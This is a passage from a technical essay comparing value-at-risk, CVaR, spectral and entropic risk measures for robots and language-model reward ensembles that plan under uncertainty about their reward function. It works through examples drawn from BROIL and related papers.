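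There is one important case in which an exact solution is practical. Ghavamzadeh and colleagues note that if the transitions are known and the rewards have a normal (Gaussian) distribution, the problem becomes a second-order cone program, a standard type of convex problem that existing software solves efficiently. Suppose the posterior for the rewards has mean r̄ and covariance matrix Σ. A policy with occupancies u has the return u·r, a weighted sum of normal variables, so its return is also normal, with mean u·r̄ and standard deviation √(uᵀΣu). The 5% point of a normal distribution lies 1.645 standard deviations below its mean, so

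VaR at the worst 5% = u·r̄ − 1.645 √(uᵀΣu)

The planner maximises this expression over the polytope of achievable occupancies. The first term is linear and the second is a concave penalty, so every local maximum is also a global maximum. The same holds for any tail level up to 50%.

Unlike the mean, the formula favors hedging. Suppose a robot can divide its time between two tasks whose rewards are independent, each with a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 5. Working on only one task scores 10 − 1.645 × 5 = 1.8. Splitting the time equally keeps the mean at 10 but cuts the standard deviation to 3.5, which raises the score to 4.2.

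### Why confidence regions are too cautious

When value-at-risk is too hard to optimize exactly, a common substitute is to build a region that contains the true model with, say, 95% probability and choose the policy with the best worst-case return in that region. That worst-case return is a valid guarantee at 95% confidence, but it is often lower than necessary.

*Percentile Criterion Optimization in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Lobo, Zick and colleagues, 2023) gives a four-state example in which the rewards are known and the transitions are uncertain. From the starting state, the system moves to one of two good states, each worth 0.25, or to a bad state worth −1. The average probability of the bad state under the posterior is about 5%. At a tail level of 20%, the paper reports a VaR of 0.17, whereas the region method guarantees only 0.025. (An exact calculation from the stated distribution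 gives a VaR of 0.15, which doesn't affect the point.) The region method's guarantee is so low because the worst model in the region gives the bad state a probability of 18%. Under the posterior, the true probability has only about a 2% chance of exceeding that, so a user who asked for 80% confidence in effect gets a guarantee at about 98%.

The region is too large because it has to contain the whole model. Part of its size covers uncertainty about how the probability divides between the two good states, even though that division doesn't affect the return. More generally, the method builds the region before it chooses a policy, so the guarantee covers every policy at once, although the user needs it for only one. Lobo and colleagues prove that, with plenty of data, the region must in some directions be wider than necessary by a factor that grows with the square root of the number of states.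 At a tail level of 5%, their formula gives a factor of at least 1.9 for five states and 5.0 for fifty.

If the reward is a weighted sum of ten features and the posterior for the weights is normal, an ellipsoid that contains the true weights with 95% probability extends 4.3 standard deviations from the mean in every direction. Planning for the worst weights in that ellipsoid therefore deducts 4.3 standard deviations from the mean return, but a 95% guarantee for the chosen policy requires deducting only 1.645.

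Lobo and colleagues calculate VaR at each step of the plan instead of building a region. In an inventory problem with 30 states, their policy scored 458 at the target percentile on models held out from training, compared with 370 and 199 for two standard regions. But a region with carefully tuned weights scored 454, and a policy that balanced the mean against the average of the worst cases scored 461. The stepwise method is also overly cautious, because its formal guarantee requires dividing the tail level by the number of states. With fifty states, an overall 5% becomes 0.1% per state.

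### Harm beyond the quantile

VaR doesn't depend on how bad the excluded cases are. If the worst return from crossing the uncertain ground is −50,000 instead of −500, the mean falls to −2,470, but VaR at the worst 10% is still 0 and the robot still crosses. VaR also doesn't depend on how large the best returns are. With VaR at the worst 5%, the robot would take the detour even if the best return from crossing were 50,000 instead of 50.

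Majumdar and Pavone illustrate the problem with two sets of costs, where lower is better:

| Probability | Cost of the first option | Cost of the second option |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.4 | 2 | 1.99 |
| 0.2 | 3 | 10,000,000,000 |

At a tail level of 30%, the first option has a VaR of 2 and the second a VaR of 1.99. A robot that minimises VaR picks the second, accepting a 20% chance of a loss of ten billion to lower VaR by 0.01. A tail level of 10% would reverse the choice, but a disaster with a probability of 9% could then leave VaR unchanged.

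Optimisation makes this worse, because a planner that maximises VaR gains by moving harm into the excluded cases. Suppose a robot can take a shortcut up to 100 times a day. Each use is worth 1 under hypotheses with a total probability of 96%, and −1,000 under the other 4%. The mean value of a use is about −39, but VaR at the worst 5% rises by 1 with every use, so the robot takes the shortcut 100 times. Giving 4% probability to an exploit being very harmful therefore does not prevent reward hacking at this tail level.

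Basak and Shapiro found the same behaviour in a model of an investor who maximises expected utility but must keep the probability of ending below a fixed level of wealth at or under α. The investor's best strategy is to insure against moderately bad market outcomes and leave the worst ones, with a total probability of exactly α, uninsured because they are the most expensive to insure against. The investor pays for the insurance partly by accepting even less wealth in those worst outcomes. Under standard assumptions about preferences and prices, expected extreme losses are at least as large as they would be without the limit. Berkelaar, Cumperayot and Kouwenberg built on this model and found that VaR-based risk management tends to reduce market volatility but in some cases makes extreme losses more likely.

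These investors face random markets, not an uncertain reward, and VaR is a constraint on them instead of their objective, but the same mechanism applies to planners too. A planner that is allowed to ignore 5% of its reward hypotheses will tend to ignore the ones hardest to satisfy, and nothing in its objective limits the harm under those hypotheses.

VaR ignores how bad outcomes are beyond its threshold, but this matters little when returns are normally distributed. The average of the worst 5% is then 2.06 standard deviations below the mean, not far beyond the VaR at 1.645. A policy can have a disastrous tail only if it has a low mean or a large standard deviation, and VaR penalises both. This doesn't hold for a reward posterior with a small probability of something terrible.

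Basak and Shapiro propose limiting the expected size of losses as well as their probability. An investor under this limit still leaves the worst outcomes partly uninsured but has more wealth in them than an investor with no limit. Banking regulators have moved in a similar direction. Majumdar and Pavone note that in 2014 the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision replaced VaR in its market risk guidelines with conditional value-at-risk, which averages losses over the worst cases, whereas VaR gives only the threshold where those cases begin.

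## The case for CVaR and spectral risk measures

Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) is the average return over a specified worst fraction of the posterior. In the crossing example, the worst 10% of the posterior consists of a 5% probability of −500 and a 5% probability of −40, so crossing has a CVaR of −270. The detour always scores −10, so the robot takes it. A robot using value-at-risk (VaR) at the same tail level would cross.

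Unlike VaR, CVaR depends on how bad the worst cases are. If the worst return from crossing is −50,000 instead of −500, CVaR at the worst 10% falls from −270 to −25,020. A planner also can't raise its CVaR by moving harm into the tail. The shortcut in the earlier example is worth 1 per use under 96% of the posterior and −1,000 under the other 4%. Each use lowers CVaR at the worst 5% by about 800, so a robot that maximises CVaR never takes the shortcut.

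Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999), in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*, report a similar contrast for a hedged portfolio of options. The portfolio had a 95% probability of gaining at least 205,927, but in the remaining 5% of cases it lost 1,183,040 on average.

As the tail level rises, CVaR moves from the worst case towards the mean. The CVaR of crossing is −500 at a tail level of 5% (the worst 5% of outcomes), −90 at 30% and +5 at 100%, where CVaR equals the mean. Crossing has a higher CVaR than the detour only when the tail level is above 75%.

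### Computing CVaR from a list of hypotheses

Many papers define CVaR as the expected return given that the return is no higher than VaR. *Online Bayesian Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which keeps a posterior over both rewards and transitions, is a recent example. This definition works for continuous distributions but can fail for a list of sampled reward functions. In the crossing example, VaR at the worst 10% is 0, and the hypotheses with returns of 0 or less have a total probability of 30%. The conditional expectation is therefore −90, whereas the average over the worst 10% is −270. Acerbi notes in *Risk Aversion and Coherent Risk Measures* (2001) that CVaR defined this way is not coherent in general.

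The remedy is to count exactly the stated share, splitting a hypothesis if necessary. For the worst 7%, the average includes the whole 5% at −500 and two of the five percentage points at −40, giving −369. Rockafellar and Uryasev (2002) extended CVaR to distributions that require this splitting in *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions* and found that it remains coherent.

Their earlier paper contains the formula that made CVaR practical to optimise. Written for returns, where higher is better, it is

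CVaR_ε(X) = max over σ of [ σ − (1/ε) · E[(σ − X)₊] ]

Here σ is a threshold, not a standard deviation. The shortfall (σ − X)₊ is the amount by which the return X falls below σ, or zero if it doesn't.

We can see why the formula works by raising σ by a small amount δ. The first term grows by δ. The shortfall grows by δ under every hypothesis whose return is below σ, so the second term grows by δ × P(X < σ)/ε. The expression therefore rises while P(X < σ) is less than ε and falls once it exceeds ε, so the maximum is at the VaR. If exactly a share ε of the posterior lies below the VaR, the expected shortfall there is ε times the gap between the VaR and the average return in that share. Dividing the shortfall by ε and subtracting the result from the VaR leaves that average.

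For crossing at the worst 10%, the expression takes these values:

| Threshold σ | σ minus ten times the expected shortfall |
|---|---|
| −500 | −500 |
| −100 | −300 |
| −40 | −270 |
| 0 | −270 |
| 40 | −350 |

The maximum is −270, which is the correct CVaR, and every threshold from −40 to 0 attains it. Rival definitions of VaR give −40 and 0 in this case, so CVaR is the same whichever definition is used.

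The formula lets a planner search for the policy and the threshold σ together, without first working out which hypotheses are in the tail. A policy's return is linear in its occupancies u, so the shortfall is convex in u and σ. The objective is therefore concave, and every local maximum is a global one.

With 100 equally weighted hypotheses and a tail level of 5%, for example, a policy's CVaR is its lowest average return over any five hypotheses. This is a minimum of linear functions, so it is concave. VaR is not concave in general, which makes it much harder to maximise. CVaR is also never higher than VaR at the same level, so a policy with a CVaR of at least c also has a VaR of at least c.

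### Spectral measures as mixtures of CVaRs

CVaR gives equal weight to everything in the tail and no weight to anything else. A spectral risk measure allows the weight to decline gradually. Acerbi, whose paper appeared in a journal in 2002 as *Spectral measures of risk*, defines it by a weighting function φ. In terms of returns,

M(X) = ∫₀¹ φ(p) q(p) dp

where q(p) is the return at quantile p, counting from the worst (p = 0) to the best (p = 1). The function φ must never be negative, must never increase as p increases, and must have a total area of 1. The table shows several weightings and the scores they give to crossing.

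| Measure | Weight φ(p) | Score for crossing |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1 everywhere | +5 |
| CVaR at the worst 10% | 10 on the worst tenth, 0 elsewhere | −270 |
| Half the mean plus half that CVaR | 5.5 on the worst tenth, 0.5 elsewhere | −132.5 |
| Buchak's risk-weighted utility with r(p) = p² | 2(1 − p) | −31.25 |
| VaR at the worst 10% (not spectral) | All on a single quantile | 0 |

Buchak's theory therefore overlaps with this family. Whenever her risk function curves upwards, as p² does, risk-weighted utility is a spectral measure of utility.

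Acerbi proves that a weighted average of quantiles is coherent exactly when φ meets the three conditions. In his words, "a measure is coherent if it assigns bigger weights to worse cases". To see why, suppose two reward hypotheses are equally likely, and a measure gives a weight of 0.25 to the worse return and 0.75 to the better one. Policy A returns 0 under the first hypothesis and 1 under the second, and policy B does the reverse, so each scores 0.75. A robot that tosses a coin to choose between them has an expected return of 0.5 under both hypotheses, so it scores only 0.5. The measure penalises hedging, which violates concavity.

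The spectral measures are exactly the mixtures of CVaRs. In the third row of the table, the graph of φ is a staircase with a height of 5.5 up to p = 0.1 and 0.5 from there to p = 1. It can be cut into two horizontal slabs. The bottom slab is 0.5 high and runs the full width, so its area is 0.5 and it contributes half the mean, which is CVaR at 100%. The upper slab is 5 high and 0.1 wide, so its area is also 0.5, and it contributes half of CVaR at the worst 10%. Any staircase that never rises can be cut up this way, and the areas of the slabs add up to 1. A smooth φ requires infinitely many thin slabs. For φ(p) = 2(1 − p), the mixture includes CVaR at every level ε, with density 2ε. Conversely, every mixture of CVaRs is a spectral measure because each CVaR has a weighting that never rises, so the mixture's weighting never rises either.

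The same family also follows from six axioms. Majumdar and Pavone cite a theorem that a measure satisfies monotonicity, translation invariance, positive homogeneity, subadditivity, comonotone additivity and law invariance if and only if it is a mixture of CVaRs. Their version includes the worst case, which is the limit of CVaR as the tail level goes to zero. They recommend this family for robots. A designer who accepts all six axioms only has to choose the weights in the mixture.

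### Caution as doubt about the posterior

Coherent measures have a second interpretation, which answers part of the case for the mean. Majumdar and Pavone give the general result for costs. In terms of returns, any coherent measure can be written as

ρ(X) = min over Q in 𝒬 of E_Q[X]

where 𝒬 is a fixed set of probability distributions over the hypotheses. The measure is thus the lowest mean return under any distribution in the set. For CVaR at tail level ε, the set contains every reweighting of the posterior that multiplies no hypothesis's probability by more than 1/ε. At the worst 10%, the limit is a factor of ten. The least favourable reweighting for crossing raises the probabilities of −500 and −40 from 5% to 50% each, and the mean is then −270.

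If the posterior understates the probabilities of some hypotheses by at most a factor of 1/ε, the mean return under the correct probabilities is therefore at least as high as the CVaR. Such errors were the weakest point in the case for the mean, since raising the probability of −500 from 5% to 8% was enough to make the detour better. Crossing and the detour tie at a tail level of 75%, which corresponds to a factor of 4/3. A robot should therefore take the detour if it needs protection against true probabilities more than a third higher than the posterior's.

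The result also narrows the gap between CVaR and expected utility theory. Because returns are linear in the occupancies, the minimax theorem implies that a policy with the highest CVaR also has the highest mean under at least one of the reweighted posteriors. The robot in the earlier example can make ninety staples, or fifty staples and fifty paperclips, and assigns 60% probability to only staples mattering. Under CVaR at the worst 10%, ninety staples score 0 and the mixed batch scores 50, so the robot makes the mixed batch. It would make the same choice if it maximised the mean with 50–50 beliefs.

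In *Risk-Averse Model Uncertainty for Distributionally Robust Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Queeney and Benosman (2023) use this equivalence for uncertain transitions. They apply a coherent risk measure to a distribution over transition models at each step and prove that the resulting problem is equivalent to planning against the worst reweighting of that distribution. Their method therefore gives a robustness guarantee without training an adversary to find the worst model.

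This protection does not extend to outcomes given zero probability, because multiplying zero by any weight still gives zero. *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (2026) tests route planning from a fixed dataset in which one hazardous cell appears only a few times. An agent that applied CVaR to a single best estimate of the crash probability was unsafe while data on the hazard were scarce. The usual best estimate is zero until the data contain a crash, so CVaR has no crashes to include in its average. A second agent applied the same CVaR rule to a set of plausible distributions and avoided the risky route throughout. The uncertainty in this example was about crashes, not the reward function, but a reward posterior that omits the true hypothesis has the same defect.

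### BROIL

Brown and colleagues applied CVaR to learned rewards in a method they call BROIL, after the initials of their paper's title. It maximises

λ × mean + (1 − λ) × CVaR

where λ is between 0 and 1. Setting λ to 1 gives the mean, and setting it to 0 gives pure CVaR. The planner starts with N sampled reward functions r₁, …, r_N with probabilities pᵢ, usually 1/N each. It then solves the following problem:

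maximise λ Σᵢ pᵢ (rᵢ·u) + (1 − λ) [ σ − (1/ε) Σᵢ pᵢ zᵢ ]

subject to

- zᵢ ≥ σ − rᵢ·u and zᵢ ≥ 0 for every hypothesis i
- Σₐ u(s, a) = p₀(s) + γ Σ P(s | s′, a′) u(s′, a′) for every state s, where the right-hand sum runs over all pairs (s′, a′)
- u(s, a) ≥ 0 for every state and action

The variables are the occupancies u, the threshold σ and one shortfall zᵢ per hypothesis. The first line of constraints makes each zᵢ at least as large as the true shortfall. Since a larger zᵢ lowers the score, the solver sets it exactly equal to the shortfall whenever it affects the score. The second line is the accounting constraint on achievable occupancies, with p₀(s) the probability of starting in state s. (The standard-form version in the paper's appendix has a plus sign before the shortfall term where a minus is needed. With a plus, a solver could raise the score without limit by inflating the shortfalls.)

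The objective and all the constraints are linear, so this is a linear program. With S states, A actions and N reward hypotheses, it has S × A + N + 1 variables, a number that grows linearly with the number of hypotheses, not with the number of possible tails. Linear programs are solvable in polynomial time, so BROIL is a polynomial-time method. This formulation works because all the reward hypotheses share one polytope of achievable occupancies.

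The linear program for a grid with 3,600 states took about two minutes on a laptop, excluding the time needed to sample the posterior. Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning typically solves a planning problem for every reward function it considers, which Brown and colleagues acknowledge is difficult in complex control tasks. Javed and colleagues later developed a policy-gradient version, PG-BROIL, for problems too large for a linear program.

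### Two case studies

In Brown and colleagues' first case study, a factory's machines age through four states, and in each state the owner can replace parts or do nothing. Replacement has a normally distributed cost. Doing nothing has a low expected cost, but the cost follows a gamma distribution whose upper tail gets longer as the machine ages. There are no demonstrations, so the planner draws 2,000 reward functions from the prior given by these cost distributions and uses CVaR at the worst 1%.

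With λ = 1, the policy never replaces parts, since doing nothing is cheaper on average in every state. With λ = 0, it always replaces them in the oldest state and does so with some probability in the second and third. Intermediate values of λ produce policies that replace parts less often than with λ = 0. Randomising hedges against uncertainty about the two costs. A planner that maximises the mean never needs to randomise, because a linear objective has a maximum at a corner of the polytope, and each corner is a deterministic policy. CVaR is concave, so its maximum can lie between corners.

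Brown and colleagues report that giving up a little mean return greatly improved CVaR. That is plausible when losses have long tails, but the worst 1% of 2,000 samples contains only twenty reward functions. The planner also optimized its policy on those samples, so the CVaR computed from them will tend to be too high, just as the estimated value of a top-ranked option tends to be.

In the second case study, a robot moves around a grid of white and red cells towards an exit in the bottom right corner, without knowing the reward for either colour. It sees one demonstration, which suggests that white is better than red and that leaving the grid is good. The demonstration doesn't cover the top right, where the shortest way out passes through red cells. Brown and colleagues drew 2,000 reward functions from the posterior and used CVaR at the worst 5%.

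They also tried a second version of BROIL, which measures each return relative to the demonstrator's return under the same hypothesis. The policies were as follows:

| Method | Behaviour |
|---|---|
| Mean (λ = 1) | Takes a shortcut through red cells |
| CVaR of the return (λ = 0) | Takes a shortcut through the red cell at the far right |
| CVaR relative to the demonstrator (λ = 0) | Avoids red completely |
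| CVaR relative to the demonstrator, larger λ | Increasingly willing to cut through red |
| Linear Programming Apprenticeship Learning, a worst-case method | Avoids red but moves very randomly and doesn't always leave quickly |
| Maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning, a risk-neutral method | Moves very randomly, sometimes through red and sometimes away from the exit |

A cautious measure can favour an action that looks risky to a person. The policy with the highest CVaR crosses a red cell because some hypotheses in the posterior give white cells a very low reward and red cells only a slightly lower one. Under those hypotheses, the long way round is more dangerous because it crosses so many white cells. When the policy's performance is measured relative to the demonstrator, who also walked on white, low rewards for white matter less, and the remaining risk comes mostly from red.

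The pure CVaR policy also departed from the demonstration in one state, under a posterior that allowed for occasional mistakes by the demonstrator. When Brown and colleagues assumed a more reliable demonstrator, the policy matched every demonstrated action.

BROIL had a better mean and a better CVaR than the two older methods. But BROIL maximises a combination of those two quantities, and Brown and colleagues scored all the policies on the posterior, without choosing a true reward. The comparison shows how much the older methods gave up on these two measures, but it is not evidence that a person would prefer BROIL's policies. The two test problems were also small and purpose-built, so they can't settle how the method performs elsewhere.

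### What the axioms leave open

BROIL's objective is a spectral measure because it mixes the mean, which is CVaR at 100%, with CVaR at the tail level ε. It puts a weight of λ + (1 − λ)/ε on the worst fraction ε of cases and λ on the rest. With λ = 0.5 and ε = 10%, these are the weights of 5.5 and 0.5 in the table above, so the worst tenth of the posterior counts eleven times as much per unit of probability as the rest.

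In the crossing example, the mixture scores 5λ − 270(1 − λ). This exceeds −10 only if λ is above about 0.945, so the robot takes the detour for most values of λ. At that threshold, the worst tenth has a weight of 1.49 and the rest 0.945, so the robot takes the detour even if the worst tenth gets only slightly more than one and a half times the weight of the rest. In the staples example, the robot makes ninety staples only if λ is above about 0.926.

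A designer has to choose λ and ε, and the coherence axioms don't determine either. Acerbi finds no natural choice of φ on financial grounds and treats it as expressing the investor's own attitude to risk. *Spectral Risk Measures and the Choice of Risk Aversion Function* (2007) derives the weights from standard utility functions. Exponential utility gives measures with intuitive properties, but power utility, which is just as respectable, can give perverse ones.

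*Risk Concentration and the Mean-Expected Shortfall Criterion* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2021) comes closer to deriving BROIL's formula. Its key axiom is concentration aversion. Suppose a robot has two tasks, each with a fixed distribution of returns. The combined return must score no higher when both tasks have their worst results under the same hypotheses than when they don't. The "worst" results are those in a tail of some fixed probability. The paper proves that a measure satisfies this axiom only if it is a function of the mean and CVaR at that tail level. BROIL's objective qualifies for every value of λ.

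Adding monotonicity, translation invariance and a continuity condition leaves only pure CVaR. The continuity condition rules out the mean. Suppose a policy returns n with probability 1/n and 0 otherwise. As n grows, the chance of any gain approaches zero, but the mean stays at 1. The condition excludes any measure that keeps assigning value to such a gain. A designer who accepts all these axioms must set λ to 0 but still has to choose the tail level.

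People have often set the tail level by convention. Han and colleagues note that banking regulators proposed replacing VaR at the worst 1% with CVaR at the worst 2.5%. For normally distributed returns, the two are almost identical, at 2.33 and 2.34 standard deviations below the mean. Learned rewards have no comparable convention.

### Indifference above the tail and domination within it

Pure CVaR depends only on returns in the tail. If the best return from crossing were 50,000 instead of 50, crossing's CVaR at the worst 10% would still be −270, and the robot would still take the detour. When two policies have the same worst tenth, pure CVaR ranks them equally even if one is better under every other hypothesis, and a solver may return either. Acerbi recommends that anyone who cares about such differences use a φ that is positive everywhere. BROIL's φ is positive everywhere whenever λ is above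 zero, and even a very small λ rules out a policy that is never better than another and is worse under some hypotheses.

Brown and colleagues warn that optimising only for rare events can lead to nonsensical caution, such as a self-driving car that never merges onto a busy highway. McCarthy, Marinescu and colleagues (2025) observed something similar in *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*. In a simulated maze with a short, risky path and a long, safe one, an agent with a CVaR limit on its costs took neither and never reached the goal. They attribute this to timid exploration caused by an overestimate of the long path's cost, so CVaR alone was not at fault. The risk in the maze also came from chance rather than uncertainty about the reward.

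The opposite problem is that a single far-fetched hypothesis can dominate the tail. Suppose an action is worth 10 under hypotheses with a total probability of 99.9%, and −L under one strange hypothesis with a probability of 0.1%. Doing nothing is worth 0. A robot that maximises the mean acts as long as L is below 9,990. With CVaR, that limit falls to 490 at the worst 5% and 90 at the worst 1%. With VaR at either level, the robot acts no matter how large L is. Extreme hypotheses also affect the mean, but CVaR at tail level ε can multiply their influence by 1/ε.

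Brown and colleagues limited this effect by scaling every sampled vector of reward weights to length 1, so that no hypothesis can assign arbitrarily large losses. But the scaling also prevents the posterior from representing a real catastrophe as much worse than an ordinary failure.

Sampling also makes the influence of rare hypotheses erratic. If a hypothesis has a probability of 0.05%, a list of 2,000 independent samples will omit it about 37% of the time, and the planner then has no protection against it. If it appears once and falls in the worst 1%, it is one of the 20 samples that CVaR averages. At a return of −1,000,000, that one sample lowers the policy's CVaR by about 50,000.

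## The case for the entropic risk measure

CVaR's weights fall to zero at the edge of the tail. The entropic risk measure has no such boundary. It transforms returns exponentially, so each further step down lowers the score more than the step before:

ρ_θ(X) = −(1/θ) · log E[exp(−θX)]

The logarithm is the natural one, and θ is a positive number that sets the degree of caution. If every hypothesis gives the same return, that return is the score. As θ approaches zero, the score approaches the mean, and as θ grows, the score approaches the worst return. For the robot at the edge of the uncertain ground, the score for crossing falls from +5 towards −500 as θ rises, and drops below the detour's −10 when θ is about 0.00165.

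### An adversary who pays to change the posterior

The exponential formula looks arbitrary, but it is the solution to a simple problem about distrust. Suppose that after the robot has chosen a route, an adversary may replace the posterior P with another distribution Q over the same hypotheses in order to lower the mean return. The adversary has to pay for the change, in proportion to the KL divergence of Q from P:

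KL(Q‖P) = Σ Q(r) · log( Q(r)/P(r) )

This sum is zero if Q equals P and grows as they move apart. It is infinite if Q gives any probability to a hypothesis that P rules out. The robot's score is what remains once the adversary has done its worst:

ρ_θ(X) = min over Q of { E_Q[X] + (1/θ) · KL(Q‖P) }

The economists Lars Hansen and Thomas Sargent proposed this criterion for decision-makers who have a best guess at the right probabilities but do not fully trust it. *Axiomatic Foundations of Multiplier Preferences* (Strzalecki, 2011) explains their approach, known as multiplier preferences. Economists usually write θ for the weight on the penalty for departing from the best-guess probabilities, so their θ is the reciprocal of the θ used here.

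The adversary's best choice is Q*, which multiplies each hypothesis's probability by exp(−θX) and rescales the results to sum to 1. Taking logarithms in the definition of Q* gives X = ρ_θ(X) − (1/θ) log(Q*/P) under every hypothesis. Averaging this over any distribution Q and adding the penalty (1/θ) KL(Q‖P) gives ρ_θ(X) + (1/θ) KL(Q‖Q*). A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions match, so the minimum is ρ_θ(X), at Q = Q*. *The Uniqueness of Exponential Second-Order Expected Utility* (Hashidate, 2026) gives a similar proof.

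| θ | Score for crossing | Adversary's probability for the −500 hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 4.3 | 5.3% |
| 0.001 | −3.2 | 8.2% |
| 0.002 | −14.3 | 13.2% |
| 0.01 | −209.7 | 91.2% |
| 0.1 | −470.0 | almost 100% |

At θ = 0.001, the adversary lowers the mean return from 5 to −12.7 and pays 9.5 for doing so, which leaves −3.2.

CVaR and the entropic risk measure both score a policy under the least favourable reweighting of the hypotheses. CVaR caps the factor by which each hypothesis's probability can be multiplied (at ten, for the worst 10%), while the entropic measure penalises reweighting but sets no cap. At θ = 0.01, it multiplies the probability of −500 by 18.

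The entropic measure is more sensitive than CVaR to far-fetched hypotheses because it doesn't cap how much the adversary can increase a hypothesis's probability. The adversary instead incurs a penalty, which is (1/θ) log(1/p) for moving all the probability onto a hypothesis that had probability p. At θ = 0.1 the penalty is 30 for the −500 hypothesis, which explains the −470 in the table. For a one-in-a-million hypothesis the penalty is only 138, so a loss of 10,000 under that hypothesis would give a score of about −9,860. CVaR at the worst 5% multiplies the hypothesis's probability by at most 20, so the same loss would lower the score by only about 0.2. If the posterior has a heavy enough tail of bad returns, the entropic score is minus infinity.

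### Ambiguity and the sure-thing principle

A second justification comes from research on ambiguity, which is uncertainty about the probabilities themselves. Daniel Ellsberg's example has two urns, each with 100 red and black balls. One holds fifty of each colour, and the other holds an unknown mixture. Most people don't mind which colour they bet on, but would rather bet on the urn with the known mixture. No single assignment of probabilities makes those choices maximise expected utility.

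Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2005), in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity*, explain such choices in two stages. The decision-maker first computes an option's expected utility under each probability model that might be right, then applies an increasing function φ to each result and averages over the models. This is ordinary expected utility if φ is a straight line, but if φ is concave (curves downwards), the decision-maker dislikes disagreement between the models.

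A reward hypothesis can take the place of a probability model. The first stage then averages over chance under each hypothesis to get the return, and the second applies φ(x) = −exp(−θx) to those returns across the posterior. In the earlier example, one task is worth 100 or 0 depending on a coin toss, and the other is either always worth 100 or always worth 0, but the robot doesn't know which. At θ = 0.01, the first task scores 50 and the second scores 38.

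Many other curves would penalise disagreement. Klibanoff and colleagues single out the exponential by requiring what they call constant ambiguity attitude, which means that adding the same amount of utility to both options in every state never changes the choice between them. Only straight lines and exponentials satisfy this condition. With a logarithmic φ, a robot would become bolder if it received a fixed bonus whatever it did.

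Strzalecki derives the same measure by starting from the adversary. Many penalties on the adversary's changes are possible, but under mild conditions only a KL penalty satisfies the sure-thing principle. This principle is Savage's counterpart to the independence condition that CVaR violated in the example of the cleaning robot and the old magazines. Under the entropic measure with θ = 0.1, leaving the magazines beats recycling them by 40 to 30 in the first case and by 46.9 to 36.9 in the second. Asking the free question also scores 46.9, so the robot has no reason to avoid the answer.

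The entropic measure behaves so well here because it is a form of expected utility. Maximising ρ_θ gives the same ranking as maximising the expectation of −exp(−θX), with the return treated as if it were money. One can therefore object that it counts the same caution twice, and this objection is strongest when the learned reward already reflects the person's attitude to gambles.

A designer might also want the robot to be cautious about chance. Hashidate considers a decision-maker who applies one KL penalty to doubting each model and another to doubting the weights on the models. The two layers reduce to a single entropic measure if and only if the penalties are equally strong. A robot with equal penalties would score both tasks above at 38, so the distinction between chance and uncertainty about the reward would no longer affect its choices.

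### One formula for reward-model ensembles

Hahami and colleagues apply the adversary argument to language models. If β is the coefficient of the KL penalty in RLHF, the best policy multiplies the reference policy's probability for each answer y by exp(r(y)/β) and rescales. If r(y) is uncertain, some single number has to replace it. Their proposal for this effective reward is

r̃(y) = −β · log E[exp(−r(y)/β)]

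which is the entropic measure with θ = 1/β. The coefficient β now does two jobs, since it sets both how far the policy may move from the reference and how much the adversary pays. Hahami and colleagues acknowledge that the two need not be equal and tie them together for simplicity.

The formula can be expanded as a series:

ρ_θ = μ − (θ/2)σ² + (θ²/6)κ₃ − (θ³/24)κ₄ + …

Here μ is the mean and σ² the variance. The third term depends on skewness, and κ₃ is negative when bad returns lie further from the mean than good ones. The fourth depends on how common extreme values are compared with a normal distribution.

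Three rules that developers use to combine an ensemble's scores follow from the entropic risk measure. Averaging the scores is the limit as θ goes to zero, and taking the lowest score is the limit as θ goes to infinity. Subtracting λ times the variance from the mean matches the measure exactly if the scores are normally distributed and λ = θ/2. Developers usually tune λ by trial, but the formula gives λ = 1/(2β).

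The first two limits are weak evidence for the entropic measure, because CVaR also runs from the mean to the minimum. The link to the variance rule is more distinctive. Hahami and colleagues take that rule's success in practice as a sign that ensemble scores are fairly symmetric with a single peak, but they note that a tuned λ may compensate for badly calibrated variances. Their argument is mathematical, and they don't train a model with the formula.

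Their formula also scores each answer separately, even though a return distribution is a property of the whole policy. Suppose there are two equally likely hypotheses. Under the first, answer A is worth 10 and answer B is worth 0, and under the second, the values are swapped. At θ = 1, each answer has an effective reward of about 0.7. A policy that gives each answer half the time has a return of 5 under both hypotheses, so it should score 5. Scoring the answers separately gives it only about 0.7, because this ignores the benefit of hedging.

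### Where the variance shortcut fails

For ensembles of the usual size, Hahami and colleagues recommend keeping only the mean and variance, because a handful of scores gives poor estimates of the later terms. A policy with occupancies u then scores u·r̄ − (θ/2)uᵀΣu, which a standard quadratic program can maximise. This is exact if the posterior is normal. But a posterior with a small probability of something terrible is far from normal, and the approximation can then be wrong in either direction. The variance of crossing is 14,035.

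| θ | Exact score for crossing | Mean minus (θ/2) × variance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | −14.3 | −9.0 |
| 0.01 | −209.7 | −65.2 |
| 0.1 | −470.0 | −696.8 |

At θ = 0.002, the mean-variance shortcut penalises the risk of crossing too little. It gives crossing a higher score than the detour's −10, so a robot using it crosses, although the exact measure favours the detour. Most of the error comes from omitting the skewness term, which lowers the score for crossing to −13.3. Adding the fourth term lowers it to −14.2.

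At θ = 0.1, the shortcut's score is nearly 200 below the worst return under any hypothesis. Hahami and colleagues illustrate the same failure with an ensemble of ten in which eight members rate a suspect answer highly and two flag it. Suppose the eight give it 2 and the two give it −3. The mean is 1 and the variance is 4, so at β = 0.25 the shortcut gives −7, while the exact effective reward is −2.6. They point out that no distribution over the ensemble's scores could justify a value below the lowest score.

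The shortcut can also prefer an option that is never better, as Majumdar and Pavone showed with two robot controllers. Raising a single return raises the mean but may also raise the variance. With a variance penalty of θ/2, the added penalty exceeds the gain in the mean for any return more than 1/θ above the mean. In their example θ is 2, so that margin is half a unit, and the better controller's lowest cost is 1.5 units below its average. The exact entropic measure ranks the better controller first, with a cost of 3.379 against 3.386 for the other.

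An optimiser could exploit this flaw by making good outcomes worse. At θ = 0.1, lowering the best return for crossing from 50 to 40 raises the shortcut's score from −696.8 to −684.0. Under the exact measure, lowering a return never raises the score, because a return's effect on the score is proportional to its probability under Q*, which can't be negative.

The exact measure is also concave and smooth, which suits gradient-based training. Javed and colleagues tried it in place of CVaR after finding that training sometimes became unstable when CVaR had nearly all the weight. The two measures gave similar results.

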